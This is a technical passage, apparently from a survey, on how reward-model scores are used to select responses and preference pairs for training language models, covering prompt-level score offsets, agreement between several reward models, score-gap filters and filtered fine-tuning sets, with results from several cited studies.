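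The researchers speculate that training on many prompts with only a few responses each may push a reward model towards a single scale, since that helps it generalise. A predictable average isn't necessarily correct, because a reward model that added 2 points to every recipe would also be easy to predict.

Subtracting the average also made selection worse on other tasks. It lowered the selected news summaries' coverage of key facts for five of the six models, though one of those drops was too small to be reliable. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model.

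IFEval also shows why a high average rating may be the wrong goal for training data. Small language models wrote six responses to each of its 541 prompts, and all six passed on 218 of them. Those 218 prompts alone have 1,308 correct responses, more than the 974 to be selected. A selection could therefore have a perfect average rating and contain only prompts that the small models always got right, and training on it would probably teach a language model little.

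Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of whether the choice of scores affects training. They filtered a training pool once by raw scores and once by scores with the average subtracted, and the two selections shared less than half of their responses. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection with DPO. Two language-model judges preferred neither of the resulting models.

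This doesn't show that the two filters are equally good. Neither trained model won more than 51 percent of comparisons with the model it started from, so the training had no visible effect. The judges also usually gave inconsistent verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

### Training on the right prompt averages

A better way to fix the offset may be to train the reward model on it. The researchers trained three versions of a small reward model on HelpSteer groups of four responses. All three learned the rating differences within each prompt. One also learned the prompt's correct mean rating, another learned means that the researchers had shuffled among the prompts, and the third had no target for the mean. The table gives results on 1,123 held-out prompts, where random selection averages 2.85:

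| Target for the prompt's mean | 0.6 billion parameters: rating of selection | Pairwise accuracy | 1.7 billion parameters: rating of selection | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The version with the correct means selected better responses than the other two with all five random seeds, at both sizes. The version without a target had the highest pairwise accuracy, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked a worse model for pooled selection.

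A second experiment used HelpSteer2's preference pairs and included Bradley-Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, regression with the correct means selected responses rated 3.22 on average, compared with 3.04 for Bradley-Terry training. In best-of-4, the same two models differed by only 0.016 points, too little to distinguish from zero. These results support the advice in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to filter with regression models, but only for small models. Following that advice requires training data that contains ratings, not only preferences.

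### How much quality varies between prompts

The usefulness of a prompt's average score depends on how much response quality differs from prompt to prompt. One measure of this is the between-prompt share of the variance in ratings. It is 1 if all responses to the same prompt have the same rating, and 0 if their ratings are no more alike than those of responses to different prompts.

The share for human ratings is 0.26 in HelpSteer and about zero in HelpSteer2. The cause of this difference is unclear because the datasets used different responses, raters and procedures. In HelpSteer2, raters scored a prompt's two responses one after the other, so they may have graded the second against the first, which would hide differences between prompts. The shares for the six reward models' scores are well above those for the human ratings, at 0.45 to 0.65 on HelpSteer and 0.34 to 0.64 on HelpSteer2.

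On HelpSteer2, the researchers centred each score by subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt. This lowered the average rating of the top 30 percent for all six models, slightly for some and clearly for others, although centring might be expected to help where prompts hardly differ in rating. Even with a share of zero, both responses to some prompts are good by chance, and scores that only compare the two with each other don't reflect this.

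A scorer can look accurate overall but be poor at choosing the best of several responses to the same prompt (best-of-n) when most of the variation lies between prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's mean from both. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given.

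In this dataset, 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt means and the correlation within prompts:

$$r=\sqrt{0.81\times 0.74}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{0.19\times 0.26}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

With $r_{\text{within}}=0.27$, the second term is about 0.06. Almost all of the 0.47 therefore comes from agreement about which prompts have good responses, which does not help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

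Ties made the problem worse because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67 percent of pairs. Ordinary reward models rarely produce exact ties, so ties should affect them less. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and all of them, like GPT-5, had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The best, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement.

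Easy comparisons can also inflate the figures. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart.

For pooled selection, by contrast, the overall correlation is the right measure. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, pooled selection achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to their correlation. The HelpSteer results come close to this. The six models' rank correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.54 and their shares of the possible improvement from 41 to 56 percent, and the models rank in the same order on both measures.

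### Fixed thresholds and comparable scores

A developer might keep every response above a certain score instead of keeping a fixed share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each model that kept 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds for five of the six models kept 46 to 60 percent.

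The larger selections from HelpSteer2 had average ratings between 3.19 and 3.39, about the same as on HelpSteer, so more responses may have passed the thresholds partly because HelpSteer2's are better. Different people rated the two datasets, so the averages may not be quite comparable. But the share of poor responses rose for some models. With DPA, responses rated below 2 made up 0.4 percent of the selection on one half of HelpSteer and 8 percent on HelpSteer2.

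Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, wanted scores that would support one threshold for all prompts. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model check the user's message after each answer for signs of satisfaction with it. After discarding unclear cases, they had 186,000 responses labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

They trained on these labels by ordinal regression. For each response, the reward model predicts three probabilities: that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the expected label:

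$$r=1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would give a score of 2.6. The method treats the labels as ordered but doesn't assume equal steps between them. Like regression on human ratings, it constrains the prompt offset.

To test whether scores are comparable across prompts, the researchers used 948 held-out responses, each labelled positive or negative. They measured how often a randomly chosen positive response scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one, whatever their prompts. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. It had an advantage, though, because the test labels came from the same source and nearly the same procedure as its training labels.

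The advantage disappeared on HelpSteer's human ratings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the 8-billion-parameter version through Poolwise, it selected responses rated 3.24 on average, within the range of the six main models. Subtracting prompt averages lowered that average by 0.165. Training for comparable scores may still help predict user satisfaction, but it didn't produce a better general filter here.

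### Several reward models in one pool

None of these studies tested an ensemble in pooled selection, so any conclusions about combining scores are inferences. The most direct inference is that computing z-scores separately for each prompt removes the prompt averages that were useful on HelpSteer.

For a single model, Poolwise measured the cost of this almost exactly. With four responses to a prompt, subtracting the mean of all four is equivalent to subtracting the mean of the other three, apart from a constant factor:

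$$r_i-\bar r=\tfrac{3}{4}\,\big(r_i-\bar r_{\text{others}}\big)$$

Both versions therefore select the same responses. Subtracting the mean of the other three lowered the average rating by 0.14 to 0.21 points for all six models, so using an average of their centred scores would probably lower it too.

A per-prompt z-score also divides by the spread within the prompt, which makes the score distributions even more alike across prompts. Selection then comes close to taking the best response or two for each prompt. On one half of HelpSteer, ArmoRM's best-of-4 choices averaged a rating of 3.24, while its top 30 percent from the pool averaged 3.40. The more even coverage of prompts may be worth the lower average rating, but a developer should make that choice deliberately.

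Pool-wide z-scores preserve the differences between prompts' average scores, and averaging z-scores from several models should partly cancel each model's errors in those averages. An ensemble might therefore help more in pooled selection than in best-of-n, since most of the remaining gap on HelpSteer came from how many responses were selected from each prompt.

However, many reward models seem to share at least one offset error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. Selecting responses by these models' average score would still include too few responses to longer prompts.

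Pool-wide z-scores don't give every model equal influence within a prompt. On HelpSteer, 65 percent of the variance in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's scores lay between prompts, compared with 49 percent for ArmoRM. After both models' scores are scaled to an overall standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation within a prompt is about 0.59 for Skywork and 0.71 for ArmoRM, so ArmoRM has more influence on which response to a prompt ranks highest.

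The minimum and the penalised mean pose a harder problem, because both call for centring scores within each prompt, which discards the prompt averages. One possible compromise is to treat the two parts separately. Let $z_j$ be model $j$'s pool-wide z-score and $\bar z_j(x)$ its average for prompt $x$. The combined score for $J$ models would be

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \bar z_j(x)+\min_j\big(z_j(x,y)-\bar z_j(x)\big)$$

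The first term determines how prompts compare with one another, and the minimum applies only to differences within a prompt. Replacing the minimum with the mean gives back the plain average of pool-wide z-scores. Nobody has tested this compromise against human ratings.

Comparing such methods requires ratings for several responses to each of many prompts. Even with 378 prompts and 1,512 ratings, the confidence intervals for centring's effect on HelpSteer extended roughly 0.05 to 0.1 points to either side, about as much as the smallest effect in the table.

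## Training on preference pairs labelled by one or several reward models

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels and only their order matters. This makes it easy to test whether several reward models give better labels than one, by labelling the same pairs with each model, training a language model on each set of labels, and comparing the results. Yin and Shi (2026) ran this test in *From Individual to Common*, using pairs that are deliberately hard to order.

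### Ten thousand pairs of similar answers

A small language model wrote open-ended prompts with no checkable answer, and GPT-4o answered each one twice, giving 10,000 pairs. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a language model acting as judge, rated the quality of the answers at 9.33 out of 10 on average, with a gap of only 1.20 within a pair. One prompt was a request for a report on safety violations in construction plans, but it didn't include the plans. Both answers instead give general guidance on checking for violations.

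Yin and Shi labelled all the pairs with ArmoRM and again with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the two sets of labels agreed on 63 percent of pairs. They report 80 to 90 percent agreement between reward models on older datasets with clear quality gaps. They then used SimPO to train Gemma-2-2B-it on each set of labels. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the chat evaluations, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones that used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, but the Arena-Hard scores aren't.

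| Labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 37.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 10,000 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| Skywork-Reward | 10,000 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Only pairs on which both agree | about 6,000 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| ArmoRM, smaller subset | about 6,000 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, smaller subset | about 6,000 | 47.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
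| Agreed labels, random on disputed pairs | 10,000 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Agreed labels, reversed | about 6,000 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

Training on the pairs on which both reward models agreed worked about as well as training on the full dataset with either model's labels, and almost 4 points better than training on subsets of the same size chosen using one model's rankings. The paper does not say whether those rankings were by score gap.

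### Why dropping the disputed pairs costs so little

A label that is right with probability $p$ pushes the language model in the right direction with probability $p$ and in the wrong direction with probability $1-p$, so its net contribution is $2p-1$. When two reward models disagree about a pair, one is right and the other is wrong. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right on half of the disputed pairs, so its labels for those pairs are no better than chance. Dropping them removes 37 percent of the data but none of the net signal, even if the two models share many errors.

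The results fit this account well. Replacing the disputed labels with random ones gave 54.6, almost exactly the same as ArmoRM's own labels. Yin and Shi instead compare the 54.6 with Skywork-Reward's 56.4 and conclude that individual preferences contain some useful signal, but the comparison with ArmoRM shows no sign of one.

A random 60 percent of one model's labels, by contrast, should have only 60 percent of the net signal. Yin and Shi also trained on 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 pairs labelled by Skywork-Reward, and average scores were 2.8, 5.8 and 9.9 points higher than with random labels. The gain was nearly proportional to the number of pairs.

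Requiring more judges to agree made the results worse. Adding a third judge shrank the dataset to 4,000 pairs and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 52.2 to 50.8. Adding a fourth left 3,000 pairs and a score of 46.7. Yin and Shi attribute the fall to the shortage of data. The arithmetic above suggests why requiring a third judge to agree loses more useful labels than requiring a second. When two judges split, their votes give no reason to prefer either label, but when three split two to one, the majority is more likely to be right, so requiring unanimity discards useful labels. If the judges were equally accurate and made independent errors, the majority would be right on these split pairs exactly as often as a single judge is right overall. A majority vote would keep those labels, but Yin and Shi didn't test one. They suggest weighting pairs by the level of agreement as future work.

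### What random labels reveal

Training on random labels raised the average score from 42.6 to 46.4, which is 27 to 31 percent of the gain from real labels, depending on which of the three main label sets is compared. Supervised fine-tuning on randomly chosen answers from the same pairs gave 46.5, so imitating GPT-4o helps about as much as training on random labels.

It is less clear why SimPO improved the model with random labels. Its loss depends only on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and random labels give that difference no consistent direction. Most of the gain was on AlpacaEval 2. The 2.2-point gain on Arena-Hard is about one standard error for a test with 500 prompts.

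The direction of the real labels matters. Compared with the model trained on random labels, the model trained on the real labels scored 9.5 points higher and the model trained on reversed labels scored 9.7 points lower. The reward models therefore provided most of the benefit in this experiment, but comparing with the untrained model overstates their contribution by almost 4 points.

Many studies do not include a control run on random labels. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used two reward models to label pairs from UltraFeedback and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each labelled set with DPO. Average accuracy on three knowledge tests was 37.6 percent before training, 38.0 percent with labels from RM-R1, and 39.0 percent with labels from their own reward model, which uses search tools to check facts. Their reward model also matched UltraFeedback's reference labels on 75 percent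 of pairs, compared with 69 percent for RM-R1. The difference in labels could explain the 1-point gap between the trained models, but without the control run we cannot tell how much of the improvement over the starting model came from the labels.

### The evaluator and the length of answers

The lead that Yin and Shi report for agreed labels over the full sets is within sampling error. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard together have 1,305 prompts, so their average has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, which is too large to distinguish the scores of 54.7, 55.9 and 56.4. The lead of almost 4 points over the smaller single-model subsets is just under two standard errors of the difference, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

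The order also depends on the evaluator. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge on AlpacaEval 2, Skywork-Reward's labels gave 52.8, the agreed labels 51.4 and ArmoRM's 51.0, against 39.4 for the base model. Training on real labels helped a great deal under both evaluators, but their results differed on whether agreed labels are better than Skywork-Reward's. No people judged the answers.

The labelling models differ partly in how their labels affect answer length. Training on Skywork-Reward's labels made the language model's answers 34 percent longer than the base model's, while training on ArmoRM's labels made them 10 percent shorter and training on the agreed labels made them 17 percent longer. Skywork-Reward's highest score was on Arena-Hard, which is not corrected for length here, so the longer answers may have raised that score.

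The disputed pairs probably caused this difference. The two full datasets have the same labels on the agreed pairs and opposite labels on the disputed ones, so only the disputed labels, training settings or chance could make one model's answers 50 percent longer than the other's. The disputed labels therefore had little effect on average chat scores but a large effect on style. A developer who drops the disputed pairs avoids having to choose between the two reward models on answer length.

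One more result doesn't fit the idea that agreement identifies better labels. When Yin and Shi had Gemma3-4b-it, a small language model, label the pairs, it agreed with Skywork-Reward only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. If both were estimating the same quality with independent errors, and Skywork-Reward were right on 76 percent of pairs, Gemma's labels would be right on only about 56 percent. Yet training on them gave 54.8 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than any label set in the table. Gemma's labels may happen to match the evaluator's preferences, or labels from a model related to the one being trained may be easier to learn from. In either case, agreement with a leading reward model would be a poor test of a labeller.

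### Votes by ten copies

Developers had already used votes to find doubtful labels in human preference data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on one such dataset, HH-RLHF, using a different data order for each model. They define the preference strength of a pair as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models.

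The preference strength was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the ten models together ranked those pairs against the human label, although they had all trained on that label. To check whether the labels or the models were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4 percent of the pairs with strength close to zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

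In a typical pair near zero, someone wants a running routine and the two replies are almost interchangeable. One asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme. In a pair at the top end, one response refuses to give a singer's home address and the other gives it.

Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50 percent accurate. Flipping the labels of the lowest two tenths turned them into useful training data. Relabelling can therefore recover more useful data than filtering when the votes clearly contradict a label.

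The tenth of the pairs with the strongest preferences was not the best training set. The loss fell quickly to zero, and the researchers concluded that the reward model was learning surface patterns. Softening the labels, so that the target probability for the chosen response was slightly below 1, improved the result substantially.

This kind of vote compares reward models with a human label, whereas in Yin and Shi's experiment the reward models supplied the only labels. A vote among ten copies of a reward model trained on the same data can override random annotation errors, but not labels that follow a cue all the copies have learned. GPT-4's agreement gives some protection against such labels, although GPT-4 may favour the same cue.

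### Keeping the pairs with the widest score gaps

A developer with only one reward model can't filter by agreement, but can keep the pairs whose two scores are furthest apart. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested this on HH-RLHF. They trained a first reward model on all the data and used it to rank the pairs by score gap. They then trained new reward models on the widest 40 to 90 percent and used these in PPO. They also filtered data for DPO in a similar way, with the gap computed from a DPO-trained model. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the chosen responses in the test set:

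| Language model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Each of the two subset columns shows the best score among several subset sizes on the same test questions, which inflates both columns relative to training on all pairs. The wide-gap subsets still beat the random subsets, which had the same advantage, by 6 to 11 points. With about 500 test questions, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

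Cleaner labels probably explain much of the gain. In a sample of 512 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83 percent of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, but on fewer than half of those in the fifth with the narrowest. People supplied the labels and a reward model supplied the gaps, so the filter had two sources of information. When one reward model supplies both, a wide gap measures only that model's confidence. Lin and colleagues' filter also ignores the sign of the gap, so it keeps pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. Wang and colleagues would flip the labels on those pairs.

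The theoretical argument for the filter is weaker than the experiments. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from a single label with the loss that many repeated labels would give on average. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The difference between the two losses for one pair is then

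$$(1-p)\,\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

The paper averages the squares of the two factors separately, as if $p$ and $\Delta$ were unrelated, and concludes that pairs with a high $p$ are best. But the exact expression is zero for a tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 points and falls again for wider gaps. This is a reason to prefer wide gaps to moderate ones, but not to drop ties.

Filtering also did not make the reward models better at ordering pairs, since their accuracy on the test set was similar to that of models trained on random subsets. The models trained on filtered data did give wider score gaps, which raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the model assigns to the human label. A wider spread of scores can help PPO, as an earlier section explained, so the benefit in reinforcement learning may not carry over fully to labelling data.

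### How much to filter

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested reward-model labels and the effect of filter strength. The researchers sampled two responses to each real user request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the 40 percent of pairs with the widest score gaps, and trained the same model on them with DPO. They compared two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, with a 72-billion-parameter language model that graded each response against a checklist written for the request. Small programs helped grade the requirements that could be checked exactly.

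| Labels | IFEval, strict | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-Reward | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Both reward models improved the two chat scores, and Skywork-Reward improved them more than the checklists did. But both made the language model worse at meeting exact constraints on IFEval and FollowBench. Yin and Shi didn't measure this kind of instruction following, so their models could have a similar loss that doesn't show in the chat scores.

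The study also shows that a large score gap does not always mean a large difference in quality. When asked for a sentence containing "dense", the model wrote two acceptable sentences about forests, which Skywork-Reward scored at 33.1 and 8.0. The checklist judge scored them at 97.3 and 96.6. When the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, Skywork-Reward scored a correct translation at 25.5 and multilingual gibberish at 0. A filter based on score gaps would treat these two pairs as almost equally informative.

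In a separate test, the researchers varied the share of pairs they dropped and compared two filters. One ranked pairs by the gap in the overall checklist score, the other by the largest gap on any single item. When they dropped 20 or 40 percent of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference. When they dropped 90 percent, performance fell sharply with both filters. They conclude that some harder pairs are worth keeping, but performance may also have fallen because the training set was much smaller, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

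A rough calculation shows how much of the fall could come from size alone. Suppose the difference between a pair's two scores follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the response with the higher score is better with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$. The net signal of a pair is then $2\sigma(|\Delta|)-1$. The 40 percent of pairs with the narrowest gaps contain about 18 percent of the total signal, so dropping them does little damage. Keeping only the 10 percent with the widest gaps retains about 17 percent of the signal.

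In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared filtered preference pairs with random ones, a control that the checklist test lacked. They used DPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on sets of 10,000 pairs, drawn from a pool of 264,000 either at random or with one of several filters. Only one filter matched random selection on both of their benchmarks. It removed pairs with a rating gap below 2 points, sorted the rest into bins by gap, and took the pairs with the best chosen responses from each bin, which preserved a range of gaps. Training on 100,000 random pairs gave better results than training on any of the filtered sets.

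Lin and colleagues' much better results may be due to their data, where many human labels seem to be wrong. *LIONs* also includes human labels from HH-RLHF, but mixes them with other datasets and keeps a far smaller share of the pool. A mild filter seems worthwhile when labels are noisy, but there is little evidence for a severe filter when more pairs are available.

### Wide margins or good answers

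Filtering by gap assumes that a large difference between two responses teaches a language model more than a small one. Yin and Shi dispute this and argue that the absolute quality of the responses matters most. They compared their pairs with others that have wider gaps, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct's ratings for quality and gap:

| Pairs | Quality | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
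| None (base model) | – | – | 37.7 | 19.6 |
| Two answers from GPT-4o | 9.33 | 1.20 | 52.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-1B | – | 5.48 | 52.4 | 16.8 |
| Two answers from Llama-3.2-1B | 7.04 | 4.80 | 43.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback, open-ended prompts | 8.64 | 5.51 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| UltraFeedback, checkable prompts | 8.44 | 5.43 | 43.9 | 14.0 |

The first three sets of pairs in the table use the same prompts. Replacing one GPT-4o answer with a much weaker one widened the gap more than fourfold but didn't change the chat score. When both answers were weak, the chat score was 9 points lower despite the wide gap. Good answers therefore mattered more for chat than wide gaps in this comparison. But the best chat score came from UltraFeedback's open-ended prompts, where the answers were of lower quality and the gap was wide, so the kind of prompt matters too.

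The mathematics scores are stronger evidence against wide gaps, since every wide-gap set lowered them. The 6.8-point fall with open-ended UltraFeedback pairs is almost three standard errors. The gap may not be the cause, though, because the wide-gap sets also contain worse rejected answers and, in most cases, answers from different language models. DPO-style training can damage a model through the answers it learns to avoid.

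*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) more carefully separates the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. One set of experiments keeps the best response to each prompt as the chosen one and varies the rejected one, which changes the gap but not the quality of the chosen response. The other keeps the worst response as the rejected one and varies the chosen one, which changes both. The researchers conclude that the quality of the chosen response is the main factor. They also argue theoretically that when the rejected responses come from the model in training, DPO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The experiments define quality by reward-model scores, so they don't test whether the scores are right.

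Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are not good. They removed strong models' responses from UltraFeedback, leaving only responses from models weaker than the Llama models they were training. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

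In another test they paired the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its average by 0.4 points, although none of the answers was better than it could already write. Reversing the pairs lowered the average by 0.7. These effects are small, but the method also worked at scale. Tulu 3 8B SFT matched the official Tulu 3 model after training on pairs of responses from two small Qwen models, with the larger model's response always labelled as the better one. The official model's developers had used GPT-4o to score responses from much stronger models.

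The apparent conflict with Yin and Shi partly reflects how weak the chosen responses are. Geng and colleagues report that the chosen response must not be significantly worse than what the model in training would write. Above that threshold, the size of the quality gap mattered most. Answers from Llama-3.2-1B may fall below the threshold for Gemma-2-2B-it, although training on them still raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 6 points. The two studies also measure different things. The Tulu result is an average over 11 benchmarks, including knowledge and mathematics, while Yin and Shi's case for quality rests largely on chat and one mathematics test.

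A consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can also change a model's behaviour far more than a developer intends. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81, and the model made nearly every word a heading. DPO hardly changed the average when both responses had three headings.

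A reward model's slight bias toward length or certain formatting can create the same kind of consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. Comparing their average length and formatting before training takes little effort and would reveal the most obvious cases.

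## Fine-tuning on responses kept for their scores

In supervised fine-tuning, a reward model affects the result only through the choice of examples. Filtering produces a dataset that has higher scores than the original but is also smaller, and comparing it with a random subset of the same size separates the two effects. A developer who already has all the data also needs a comparison with the full set, since filtering is of little use if training on everything works as well.

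### Filters in published recipes

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls quality the most widely used criterion for selecting fine-tuning data. It cites Meta's Llama 3 report and the synthetic dataset Magpie as examples of measuring quality with reward models.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes one such filter in more detail. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. They scored four of the largest datasets with ArmoRM and removed every example below a threshold. They chose a separate threshold for each dataset by training on filtered versions of it, which meant they didn't have to compare ArmoRM's scores between datasets.

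In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) filtered on a far larger scale. They turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs and kept those that Flow Judge, a small language model, scored at least 4 out of 5. Flow Judge follows a written rubric that defines the top and bottom of the scale, so using one threshold for all pairs is easier to justify than it would be with Bradley-Terry scores.

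Some developers have stopped filtering answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes successive versions of an open dataset for training reasoning models. For an early version with 114,000 examples, the team checked mathematics and code answers and removed the wrong ones. For the latest version, with 1.2 million examples, they tested several answer filters and decided to use none.

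Each of the filters described here uses one scorer, and none combines scores from several reward models.

### Filtered sets against random sets

The clearest reported gain comes from ToolRM, the specialist reward model for tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues collected 16,000 training examples from four sources and used the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM to rank them in a single list. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the top half, a random half or the full set:

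| Training set | BFCL v3 | ToolAlpaca | Nexus | API-Bank 1 | API-Bank 2 | SealTools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 38.0 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 37.6 | 54.0 |
| All 16,000 | 54.1 | 43.0 | 75.5 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Random 8,000 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 74.2 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| Top 8,000 | 55.4 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 73.7 | 62.5 |

The top half beat the random half by 4.1 points on average, but the whole gain came from the two API-Bank tests. On the other four tests, the differences ranged from −2.2 to 0.5 points. Fine-tuning never improved on the original model's API-Bank scores, so selection mainly prevented a loss.

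That loss may depend on which sources the examples came from. Ranking all the examples in one list can change each source's share, which could affect API-Bank whether or not the selected answers are better. The random half also did much worse than the full set on API-Bank, which suggests that these two tests are sensitive to the exact training set. The comparison has only one random half, so it doesn't show how much the result varies from one random half to another.

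*Atla Selene Mini* compared judges trained on ArmoRM's selections with judges trained on random samples of equal size, for example 20,000 examples each, using held-out preferences and ratings. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and less on others. These runs trained judges, so they are only indirect evidence about training an assistant.

The share of bad examples in a dataset could explain such differences. Suppose a filter removes half of a dataset, including 80 percent of the bad examples. If 40 percent of the original examples are bad, the share falls to 16 percent. If only 5 percent are bad, it falls to 2 percent, a much smaller improvement for the same loss of data.

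Xu and colleagues tested selection among answers from a single good generator. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five responses to each instruction, and ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on each selection and on ordinary samples. All the training sets had the same prompts and the same number of responses. The scores are averages of Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2:

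| Model trained | Highest-scoring of five | Ordinary sample | Lowest-scoring of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.9 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.4 | 16.8 | 15.1 |

Training on the best response instead of an ordinary one raised scores by 0.2 and 0.7 points, while training on the worst lowered them by 1.7 and 1.6. Scores this low have a standard error of about 1 point, so the gains could be chance and even the losses are uncertain. The pattern is still plausible, because a good generator may often write something much worse than its usual answer and rarely something much better. If so, a reward model is more useful for removing the worst answers than for finding the best.

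The judge in Patel and colleagues' recipe also removes badly formed instructions and answers that the source document doesn't support. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same number of tokens for both. In AlpacaEval comparisons between the two, the model trained on filtered data won 61.4 percent on the larger of two corpora but only 46.5 percent on the smaller. Results on MixEval, which mostly tests knowledge, were mixed.

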